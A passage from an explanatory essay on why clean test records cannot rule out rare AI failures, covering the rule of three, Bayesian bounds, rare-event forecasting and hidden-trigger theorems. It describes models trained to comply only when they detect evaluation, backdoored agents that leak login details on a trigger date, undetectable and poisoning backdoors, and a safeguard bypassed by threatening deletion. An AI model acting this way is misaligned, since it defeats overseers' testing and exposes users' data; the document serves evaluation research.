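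For a language model, the number of inputs is far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>. A machine testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but if only one in 10<sup>4,000</sup> made sense, there would still be about 10<sup>699</sup> sensible ones. Many current models accept prompts much longer than 1,000 tokens.

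### What B could look like in an AI model

The same argument applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The test shows that the model can answer those questions, but the model could be a look-up table containing only those questions and their answers. The claim that it can answer questions *of this kind* is a universal claim, despite the word "can", because it also covers all the questions of that kind that were not on the test.

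Suppose that a model fails every question on a test for a dangerous capability. It could still have that capability, because it could contain a component that detects the test questions and gives useless answers to them, while the rest of the model answers all other questions expertly.

Nobody thinks a current model is a look-up table, because we know how developers build and train models. The test record doesn't contain that knowledge, so two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about what the results mean if they make different assumptions about the model.

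The second imaginary model is closer to reality. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply fully when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behave differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked them. The experiment shows that such a model is easy to make on purpose, but it doesn't measure how often one arises by accident.

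Software repair provides evidence on accidental disagreement. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, AI models repair real faults in programs, and hidden tests check each repair, or patch. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor examined every patch that passed, looking for a new test that the patch would fail and the reference solution would pass. The auditor found one for 26.8% of the patches. Some of these differences may be harmless, if the original fault report allowed more than one behaviour, but the rate is too high to dismiss B as merely hypothetical.

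In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the programs that defeat a checker were mostly built to do so, and that typical random programs were not like them. This is reassuring, but a trained model is not a random program, and its users include people looking for untested inputs that make it fail.

### What a refutation assumes

One leaked password refutes the claim that the agent never leaks, provided that the leak was recorded correctly. In the framework of Wu and colleagues, the evaluator sees only the verdicts of a grader, which they call a judge, and never the model's output. A recorded failure therefore refutes only the claim that the judge will never return "fail". Someone has to check that the judge was right before concluding that the agent leaked.

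A test can also catch a forbidden act only if the record shows it. If the agent sends a password over a connection that nobody logs, the run counts as clean. Even when a log shows an apparent violation, it may omit facts needed to judge it. If the log shows a password going to a private email address but not that the address belongs to the company's head of IT, a reviewer can't tell from it whether the password left the company.

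The tested system must be the one that the claim is about. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) points out that a failed test may be due to a faulty component other than the program under test. Suppose the agent asks the mail tool to send a price list, and a bug in the tool attaches a confidential file instead. The leak refutes a claim about the agent and its tools together, but not a claim about the language model alone. Similarly, a leak by last month's version doesn't refute a claim about this month's, but it is a good reason to test this month's for the same fault.

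The 2012 paper also makes a more general objection to Dijkstra's remark. If every measurement is uncertain, a test gives only probabilities, and the probability that a fault is absent is one minus the probability that it is present. Any test that is evidence about one is therefore evidence about the other. This is correct, but in practice the doubts about run 612 are much easier to resolve than the doubts about a clean record. Run 612 is a single event, and an engineer can resolve most of the doubts about it by reading the transcript and checking the address and the version number, whereas a clean record leaves doubts about every message that nobody has sent yet.

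### Repairing the failure

After run 612, the developer changes the agent, sends it the same message again and sees no leak. The repaired agent is a new system. The 999 clean logs came from the old agent, and they apply to the repaired one only if the repair changed nothing else. The argument about A and B also applies to the repaired agent, because some other agent would pass all the old tests and the retest and still fail on a different message.

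A failed test also gives little guidance on what to repair. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a tester who gets past a model's safeguard by threatening to delete the model. The test shows that the threat works, but not why the safeguard failed or which components were responsible. The developer could train the model to refuse that sentence, all threats, or all requests for the same information, but the transcript does not show which would remove the cause. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* observes that predicting with certainty that a change will fix a fault requires a precise theory of how the program behaves, which testers usually lack.

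Developers of language models repeatedly use *red teams*, people or other models who try to provoke bad behaviour, to find failures, and then train the model not to repeat them. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that even several rounds of this cannot give a dependable guarantee. One reason it gives is that attackers can search automatically for strings of text that defeat a model's training, and these strings work on a range of models. Each round is still worth doing because it can remove a real failure.

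Some repairs do cover untested cases. If the company removes every password from the agent's reach, the agent cannot leak one in response to any message. This conclusion follows from where the passwords are and what the agent can access, so it would hold even if nobody repeated run 612.

### The reply from induction

One could object that all empirical knowledge has this weakness. No finite number of observations proves a law of nature, yet people rely on such laws whenever they fly. On this view, the argument about A and B is just the problem of induction, and testers can ignore it as scientists do.

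*Miscomputation in software* (2017) uses a dialogue to compare testing a program with testing a theory. One speaker holds that tests can falsify a program but never increase confidence in it. Another gives the Bayesian reply that when a theory or a program passes a test it could have failed, the probability that it is correct goes up. The starting probability might depend on the team that wrote the program, and repeating exactly the same test does not raise it further.

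The Bayesian reply is right that passed tests are evidence, but it also makes clear where the evidence stops. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to that evidence. A and B give the record the same probability, so the ratio is 1:

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B)

If agents A and B would both pass every test, the results can't change how likely A is relative to B. A tester who thought A was a hundred times as likely as B before the tests should still think so afterwards, whether they ran a thousand tests or a million. The tests do make A more probable, because they eliminate agents that would have failed, but they make B more probable by the same factor. Confidence that the agent is A rather than B has to come from something other than the tests.

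In science, the reason for extending a result from tested cases to untested ones usually comes from theory. A chemist who measures the melting point of a few samples of pure copper expects the next sample to match, because there are good independent reasons to think that all copper atoms behave alike. An engineer who drives a forty-tonne lorry over a bridge expects it to carry a thirty-tonne one, because stress in steel rises with load. Where theory gives only weak support, scientists limit their claims. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a drug that slows growth in two lines of lung cancer cells but might not do so in a third, and might never reach the tumour in an animal. She argues that AI safety evaluations need the same care, since a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment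 has failed.

Dijkstra wanted to reason from a program's internal structure, which can connect the tested cases to the untested ones. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes studying that structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Nobody can make that argument about a model whose internals have not been examined. Its inputs also have no known scale comparable to a lorry's weight, where passing a hard test guarantees passing the easier ones. Changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer.

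Science also generally relies on measurements that do not change what they measure in unknown ways. Copper's melting point, for example, does not depend on why a chemist is measuring it. Santos-Grueiro points out that a model can respond to features of the test itself, so the choice of test can affect the behaviour it records. He concludes that passing the tests shows only that a model belongs to the class of models that comply under those test conditions, and that this class may include models that behave differently elsewhere.

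People can still generalise from tests of AI models, using what they know about how training works to argue that some versions of B are unlikely. But the argument rests on that knowledge as well as on the tests, and other people need to be able to check both. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) builds on an earlier paper by the same authors, which proposed that evaluators state and justify their assumptions as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the office agent, the tester would have to justify assuming that the agent will treat a message it has never received the same way as the messages in the 1,000 logs.

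## How much a clean test record supports

Agent B leaks the password file only when it receives the message u. The company should worry a great deal if one message in fifty is u, but very little if u arrives once in a thousand years. Tests that never include u cannot show whether the agent is A or B, but they can put an upper bound on how often it is likely to fail in use. For a language model, asking how often it fails is usually more useful than asking whether it ever does, because the literal claim "it never leaks" can be false before the first test.

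### Why claims about language models are rate claims

At each step a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z<sub>i</sub>, and a formula called the *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>

An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability at every point. The probability of a finite text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. After any prompt, the model can therefore produce any text that fits the length limit, including the command that emails the password file to a stranger. An office agent that samples this way has at least one possible run with a leak, so by Alpern and Schneider's definition it lacks the property of never leaking.

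This alone is no cause for alarm. If a harmful email had 200 tokens and each token had a one-in-a-million chance of being generated, the whole email would have a probability of 10<sup>−1,200</sup>, so nobody would ever see it. Computers also round the smallest token probabilities down to zero.

Some harmful outputs are much more likely than that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that had safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers,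 and if it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, some of these hits would be false. Even so, testing a single answer per request clearly missed many requests that the models sometimes answered harmfully.

Developers can restrict which tokens the model picks from. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 95%. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Some texts then become impossible after a given prompt, so "never" may be true, but the tester still does not know that it is. A different prompt gives a different list of likely tokens, and "never" is true only if the forbidden command is impossible after every possible prompt. With *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, each prompt has one answer, so whether the agent leaks depends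 entirely on which prompts it receives.

An output filter can reduce the probability of some failures to zero. If a short program blocks every outgoing email that contains a password, the model cannot send a password in plain text by email, whatever it writes. This conclusion comes from reading the filter's code and covers only what the code checks. A filter that is itself a language model can catch more leaks, but it makes mistakes, so it lowers their rate without eliminating them.

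A failure rate needs a stated unit, such as messages or runs. If the agent handles 200 messages in an eight-hour run and leaks a password in response to 0.1% of messages, it leaks in about 18% of runs. A rate of "less than 0.1%" is therefore a good result if it is measured per run, but can be a very bad one if it is measured per message.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in one test, and suppose that the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which a clean record would have a probability below 5%, so the largest remaining value satisfies

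(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this limit is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Drug-safety staff call this approximation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975.

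| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So after 3,000 clean tests, a system's failure rate could still be 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that would mean about 1,000 failures a day. After its 1,000 clean runs, the office agent could still leak a password on three working days in every thousand.

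The limit for a clean record depends only on the number of tests, so it is not an estimate of how often the system fails. An agent that never fails gets a limit of 2.95% after 100 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, the tester would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing a clean record. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed before the tests. The two readings give almost the same number for a tester who started out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

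The rule doesn't depend on the system's internals or the number of possible inputs. It holds for both agent A and agent B, whether there are a hundred possible prompts or 10<sup>4,699</sup>. If u made up more than 0.1% of the messages, 3,000 randomly drawn messages would include it at least 95% of the time.

### How many failures count against a rate

One leak disproves "never", but it is little evidence against "less than 0.1%". An agent that leaks in exactly 0.1% of tests will average three leaks per 3,000 tests. It will leak at least once in 95% of such batches, six or more times in about 8%, and seven or more times in about 3%. By the same 5% convention, only seven or more leaks in 3,000 tests therefore count against the claim of "less than 0.1%".

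With no failures, the 3,000 tests support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one to six failures, they neither support the claim nor count against it, and the tester needs more data. One failure raises the number of tests needed to support the claim from about 3,000 to about 4,700, and two failures raise it to about 6,300.

If run 612 had leaked a password, the office agent's record would be one leak in 1,000 runs. By the same calculation, that record would be compatible with a true leak rate as low as one in 20,000 runs or as high as one in 210. The developer who called run 612 a very special case might be right that leaks are rare, but could not confirm it from the log.

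### What the tests have to be like

The calculation requires independent tests. Suppose the tester runs 3,000 tests by sending 100 different messages 30 times each. If a leak depends on the message and hardly at all on the random choice of words, the tester learns almost nothing from the 29 repeats of each message. The upper limit on the share of messages that cause a leak is then about 3% rather than 0.1%. Repeats help with the other source of failure, the unlucky sample, which Angell and colleagues measured. To cover both sources, the tester needs many different messages and a fresh sample for each.

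The tester also has to draw test inputs from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and can vary considerably from one user to another. If an attacker chooses the messages, the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often the attacker will succeed.

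Finally, the system has to stay the same, so a repair normally resets the count of clean tests to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. A clean record is also weaker evidence if it took repeated attempts. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a batch. If a developer keeps changing the agent without improving it and runs a new batch after each change, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 versions will pass. A report that mentions only the last batch would be misleading.

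A weak grader has a simpler effect. If it notices only half the leaks, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers of critical systems had to deal with the rule of three long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini describe a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, they calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

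The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

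Butler and Finelli also used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to check whether testers could save time by finding faults, removing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the experimenters removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the data and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate was low enough. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last such bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

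Common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

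Testers can also try to save time by testing components separately and multiplying their failure rates. If an agent leaks once in 1,000 runs and a separate monitor misses one leak in 1,000, the combined rate is one undetected leak in a million runs only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A tester could measure how often two versions fail together, but if that rate is very low, measuring it takes as long as testing a single very reliable system.

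These calculations count hours because an autopilot runs continuously. Chatbots and many agents work in separate uses, so testers can count uses instead and run thousands in parallel. To support a failure rate of at most one in a billion uses, they need 3 billion uses without a failure. At one cent each, including grading, that would cost $30 million for each version of the model. Angell and colleagues note that people already send language models billions of queries a day, so real use can reach that number quickly. But any failures would already have reached users, and someone would still have to notice them.

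Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply experience with critical systems to AI. Since nobody understands in detail how a large model works, evaluators fall back on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which in their view "deliver very low confidence". They argue that getting from everyday reliability to that of a critical system takes different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with the old ones. Their verdict is right for the failure rates that aircraft require but too harsh for less demanding targets. A few thousand well-drawn tests with no failures can support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which is good enough for many office tasks.

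### What prior confidence adds

The rule of three ignores anything the tester knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it. They assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate, so that the ninth hour of a run is no more dangerous than the first. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of that rate and sees t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

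t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After the office agent's 8,000 clean hours, this observer would give it even odds of 8,000 more, and only a 9% chance of 80,000 more. The observer would need to see a billion clean hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

How confident an observer should be after a clean test record depends partly on how confident they were before it. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the observer estimates only the probability that the system has no faults and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss this method and report that n hours without failure can support a forecast of about 10n more.

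The arithmetic is short. Let θ be the prior probability of no faults, and let a be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the n hours of testing. It would survive those hours and 10n more with probability a<sup>11</sup>. After a clean test, the probability of surviving the next 10n hours is

(θ + (1 − θ)a<sup>11</sup>) / (θ + (1 − θ)a)

If θ is 90%, the least favourable value of a is about 0.78. The office agent's chance of 80,000 more clean hours is then at least about 93%, up from 9%, with the same 8,000 hours of testing.

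Almost all of the gain comes from the prior. Someone who is 90% sure that the system has no faults is already at least 90% sure that it will survive any length of time, and the clean test raises that lower bound by only about three percentage points. The 90% is hard to justify. A developer could point to earlier products. An observer who starts in ignorance and sees n successes in n projects should, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would give 90%. But the developer would have to know that all eight products were free of faults, which testing could not show either, and the new product would have to be similar to them in ways that nobody can measure.

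A language model that samples from an untruncated softmax gives every possible output some probability, so θ, the probability that it can never fail, is zero. The method still works if we replace "no faults" with "a failure rate too small to matter", such as one in a trillion uses. The developer then needs good independent grounds for believing the rate is that low.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss *bootstrapping*, in which each clean period of use justifies a longer one. This could suit an agent that starts with ten users and expands to a hundred. But the first users bear the risk, so bootstrapping is a poor way to learn about a failure that would be unacceptable even once.

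### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a query was to produce a harmful answer. Two queries may both get a safe reply even though one had a 1% chance of causing a leak and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, called the query's *elicitation probability*, either by sampling many answers to the same query or by reading off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.

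They then look at how the chance of failure on the worst query rises as the number of queries grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 10 messages has a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of causing a leak and the worst of 100 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in messages, the worst of 1,000 will have a 1% chance, the worst of 10,000 a 10% chance and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 32%. A tester could predict this from 100 messages that had all received safe replies.

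Jones and colleagues give each query with elicitation probability p the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, testing two Claude models and versions of both without safety training. The predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both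 figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average difference between predicted and actual probability was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for 10,000 queries and forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases. The researchers also tested *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They predicted how likely a model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst system prompt. The average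 error was 5 percentage points, or 14 when no prompt in the test had brought the probability above 50%.

These forecasts are useful but limited in range. Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the sources differ.

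The straight line can fail even when the source is the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a rare group of inputs that behaves differently from all the others. If each input has a probability ε of belonging to the group, the chance that it is absent from m tests but turns up in N uses is about

e<sup>−mε</sup>(1 − e<sup>−Nε</sup>)

Suppose that one message in 100,000 belongs to the group, the tester tries 1,000 messages and the company receives a million. There is then a 99% chance that the test includes no message from the group but the company receives at least one. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary messages, so a line through them carries no information about messages in the group, such as u. The rule of three still holds, because 1,000 clean tests only put the failure rate below 0.3%. The forecast goes wrong because it extrapolates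 to messages rarer than those the test sampled.

### Newer methods and what they need

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to look for rare failures by making them more common. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in ten samples and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the tester would see about 50 harmful answers, which add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

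On the paper's benchmarks, the method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's internals, so it is not black-box testing, and it can badly underestimate a type of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces. The paper also reports that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

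*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's response is bad enough to pass a set threshold, using only prompts and responses. The method starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, searches near them for prompts whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages and half of the final group passes the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could estimate the probability of extremely long responses, a costly fault, in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

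The search works because length varies by degree, so a somewhat long response helps locate a longer one. Agent B's responses provide no such clue, because it behaves perfectly until it receives u. The prompts are also strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure selects with the help of another model, and they need not resemble anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

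## Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

The limit of about 3/n on a failure rate holds only if the tester draws inputs from the same distribution as real use. Suppose an office agent leaks a password whenever someone writes to it in Polish, and one message in 10,000 in the tester's simulated office is in Polish. The tester sends 3,000 messages and sees no leak, which supports a leak rate below 0.1% for that office. The company then opens a branch in Warsaw, where half the messages are in Polish and the leak rate is therefore 50%.

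### A car tested in dry weather

Srivastava (2026) models this situation mathematically in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. A *trigger* is an input feature that changes a system's behaviour from acceptable to unacceptable. In the model, the trigger appears with probability at most ε in tests and at least δ in use, where δ is larger than ε. The system behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent.

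One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow. For a buyer in a snowy region, that trigger is present on nearly every trip. Another is a language model whose test questions include few toxic messages, although some users send almost nothing else. Both failures can happen without anyone planting a trigger. His model also covers a system that recognises when it is being tested, since the trigger is then the absence of a test, which never occurs during testing and always occurs in use.

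Srivastava scores the harm in each use with a *loss* between 0 and 1. Let ℓ<sub>0</sub> be the average loss without the trigger, ℓ<sub>1</sub> the average loss with it, and L the difference between them. If the trigger is present in a share p of uses, the risk in use is

R = pℓ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)ℓ<sub>0</sub> = ℓ<sub>0</sub> + pL

The tester runs m tests and tries to estimate R from the results.

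### Two cars with the same record

Srivastava's lower bound comes from comparing two systems, much like the comparison of agents A and B. Suppose one car drives well in all weather, and a second drives just as well except in snow. The tester has one of them but doesn't know which.

The tester picks m test drives at random. With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, none of them is in snow and both cars produce the same record. Their risks in use still differ by at least δL, because the second car has an extra loss of L on at least a share δ of its drives.

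Now consider the point halfway between the two risks. If the tester's estimate is below it, the estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for the second car. If the estimate is above it, it is wrong by at least δL/2 for the first. A record that both cars would produce leads to the same estimate for both, so the estimate is on the wrong side for one of them. If the tester is equally likely to have either car, the probability of a wrong-side estimate is therefore at least half of (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. Multiplying this by the size of the error gives

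expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

This is an average over the two cars, so the expected error is that large for at least one of them, whatever estimation method the tester uses.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the car leaves the road and 0 if it doesn't. The all-weather car never leaves the road, and the other car leaves it on half of its snowy drives, so L is 0.5. Snow falls on one test drive in 10,000 but on 80% of the buyer's drives, so the other car leaves the road on 40% of the buyer's drives.

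| Random test drives | Chance that none is in snow | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.0 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 3.7 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.5 percentage points |

After 1,000 clean drives, most testers would estimate a risk close to zero. That estimate would be right for the all-weather car but 40 percentage points too low for the other. A tester who always answered 20% would be wrong by 20 points about both.

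Srivastava's bound can be doubled to (δL/2)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. Whenever the two records match, the errors for the two cars add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2. His bound is lower because it ignores the error of estimates on the correct side of the halfway point. He also assumes, in the tester's favour, that one snowy drive is enough to tell the cars apart. If the second car sometimes drove normally in snow, the tester would need more drives.

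### How many tests it takes to meet the trigger

If the trigger has a probability of 0.001 per test, it takes 1,000 tests on average to first appear. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 tests, as with the rule of three. Srivastava calculates 2,996 tests for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

He states these numbers as a requirement, but his proof shows only that they are sufficient, because it rounds the chance of a miss up slightly. For a 95% chance of detection, 2,995 tests are already enough. The error makes almost no difference when the trigger is rare.

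In practice, the tester usually doesn't know ε. Testers can count snowy drives once they have thought of snow, but they can't count drives that contain a feature nobody has noticed. The trigger may also be missing from the tests. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to send login details to an outsider only when the system date is in 2026. The user sees the same reply either way. If every test run uses a 2025 date, ε is zero and no number of runs will reveal the leak, even though the trigger will be present every time the agent is used during 2026.

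Testers can still put an upper limit on the failure rate in use if they know how far use can differ from the tests. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in tests. The limit after n clean tests is then about 3k/n. If k is 10, testers need 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 to support a failure rate below 0.1%. In the Warsaw example, k is 5,000, so 3,000 clean tests give no useful limit.

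### Testers who choose their inputs

Drawing tests at random is a poor way to find out whether the car fails in snow. A tester who suspects that it does can take it to snowy mountains, and one who suspects that the agent fails in Warsaw can send it 20 messages in Polish. The bound with δ doesn't apply to these testers, because they choose their tests.

Srivastava has a separate bound for *adaptive* testers, who choose each input freely in the light of earlier results. It relies on a trigger that nobody could guess. Imagine a secret lottery that makes each possible message a trigger with probability ε. (His proof uses a family of mathematical functions that behave like such a lottery for any m messages.) Whatever the tester has learned so far, the next new message has a probability ε of being a trigger, so m messages include a trigger with a probability of at most mε. If they all miss, the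 record is the same as a safe system's. The resulting bound is

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker because it no longer contains δ. The lottery is as likely to make a real message a trigger as a test message, so on average only a share ε of real messages are triggers, and the risk that the tester overlooks is only about εL. With the numbers from the car example and 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.001 percentage points, about 8,000 times smaller than the 9 points for random tests. Even a tester who ignored the possibility of a trigger would be wrong by only 0.005 points on average. At a million uses a day, that is still about 50 failures a day, which would matter if each were catastrophic.

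The proof also assumes that the tester has tried only a small share of the messages users will send. If every user sent the same message, the tester could send it once and find out whether it was a trigger. This is a safe assumption for a language model, because users send far more distinct messages than anyone can test.

So a careful tester can often do much better than the first bound suggests. A trigger that is common in use is usually something people can think of, like snow or Polish, and a trigger scattered at random is rare in use as well as in tests. A trigger that is common in use but impossible to find by choosing inputs must be hidden in some other way.

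### Triggers that cryptography can hide

Cryptography can make a failure rare in tests and common in use, at least in theory. Srivastava proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are systems whose trigger for unsafe behavior is present in every real use, yet no efficient outside tester can tell them from safe systems with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof also assumes that whoever supplies the real inputs has secret information that the tester lacks.

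*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier result of this kind. A *backdoor* is a trigger planted on purpose. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves the loan. Without the key, no efficient tester who can only query the model will find even one input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor.

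For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that an efficient tester cannot detect their backdoors even with the complete model, including its weights and training data. Access to a model's internals therefore does not guarantee that a tester will find a trigger either.

All these results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The results also show only that such systems can exist, and someone would have to build one.

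A less powerful attacker might only be able to *poison* the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this attacker cannot hide a trigger as well if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on the examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to learn it.

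Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, the models and the defenders both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

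This helps defenders who have the weights and some labelled examples of the trigger, but not a black-box tester who has never seen the trigger. Kaneko treats getting representative examples as a separate problem. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who can write directly to the weights.

### What access to internals adds

Srivastava's last theorem concerns a tester who can look inside the system. This tester has a *probe*, a classifier that uses the system's internals to guess whether the trigger is present. If the probe flags a share α<sub>1</sub> of triggered inputs and correctly passes a share α<sub>0</sub> of the others, its quality is γ = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> − 1. A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and one that guesses at random has a quality of 0. To estimate the risk to within ε<sub>R</sub>, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava calculates that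 it is enough to have

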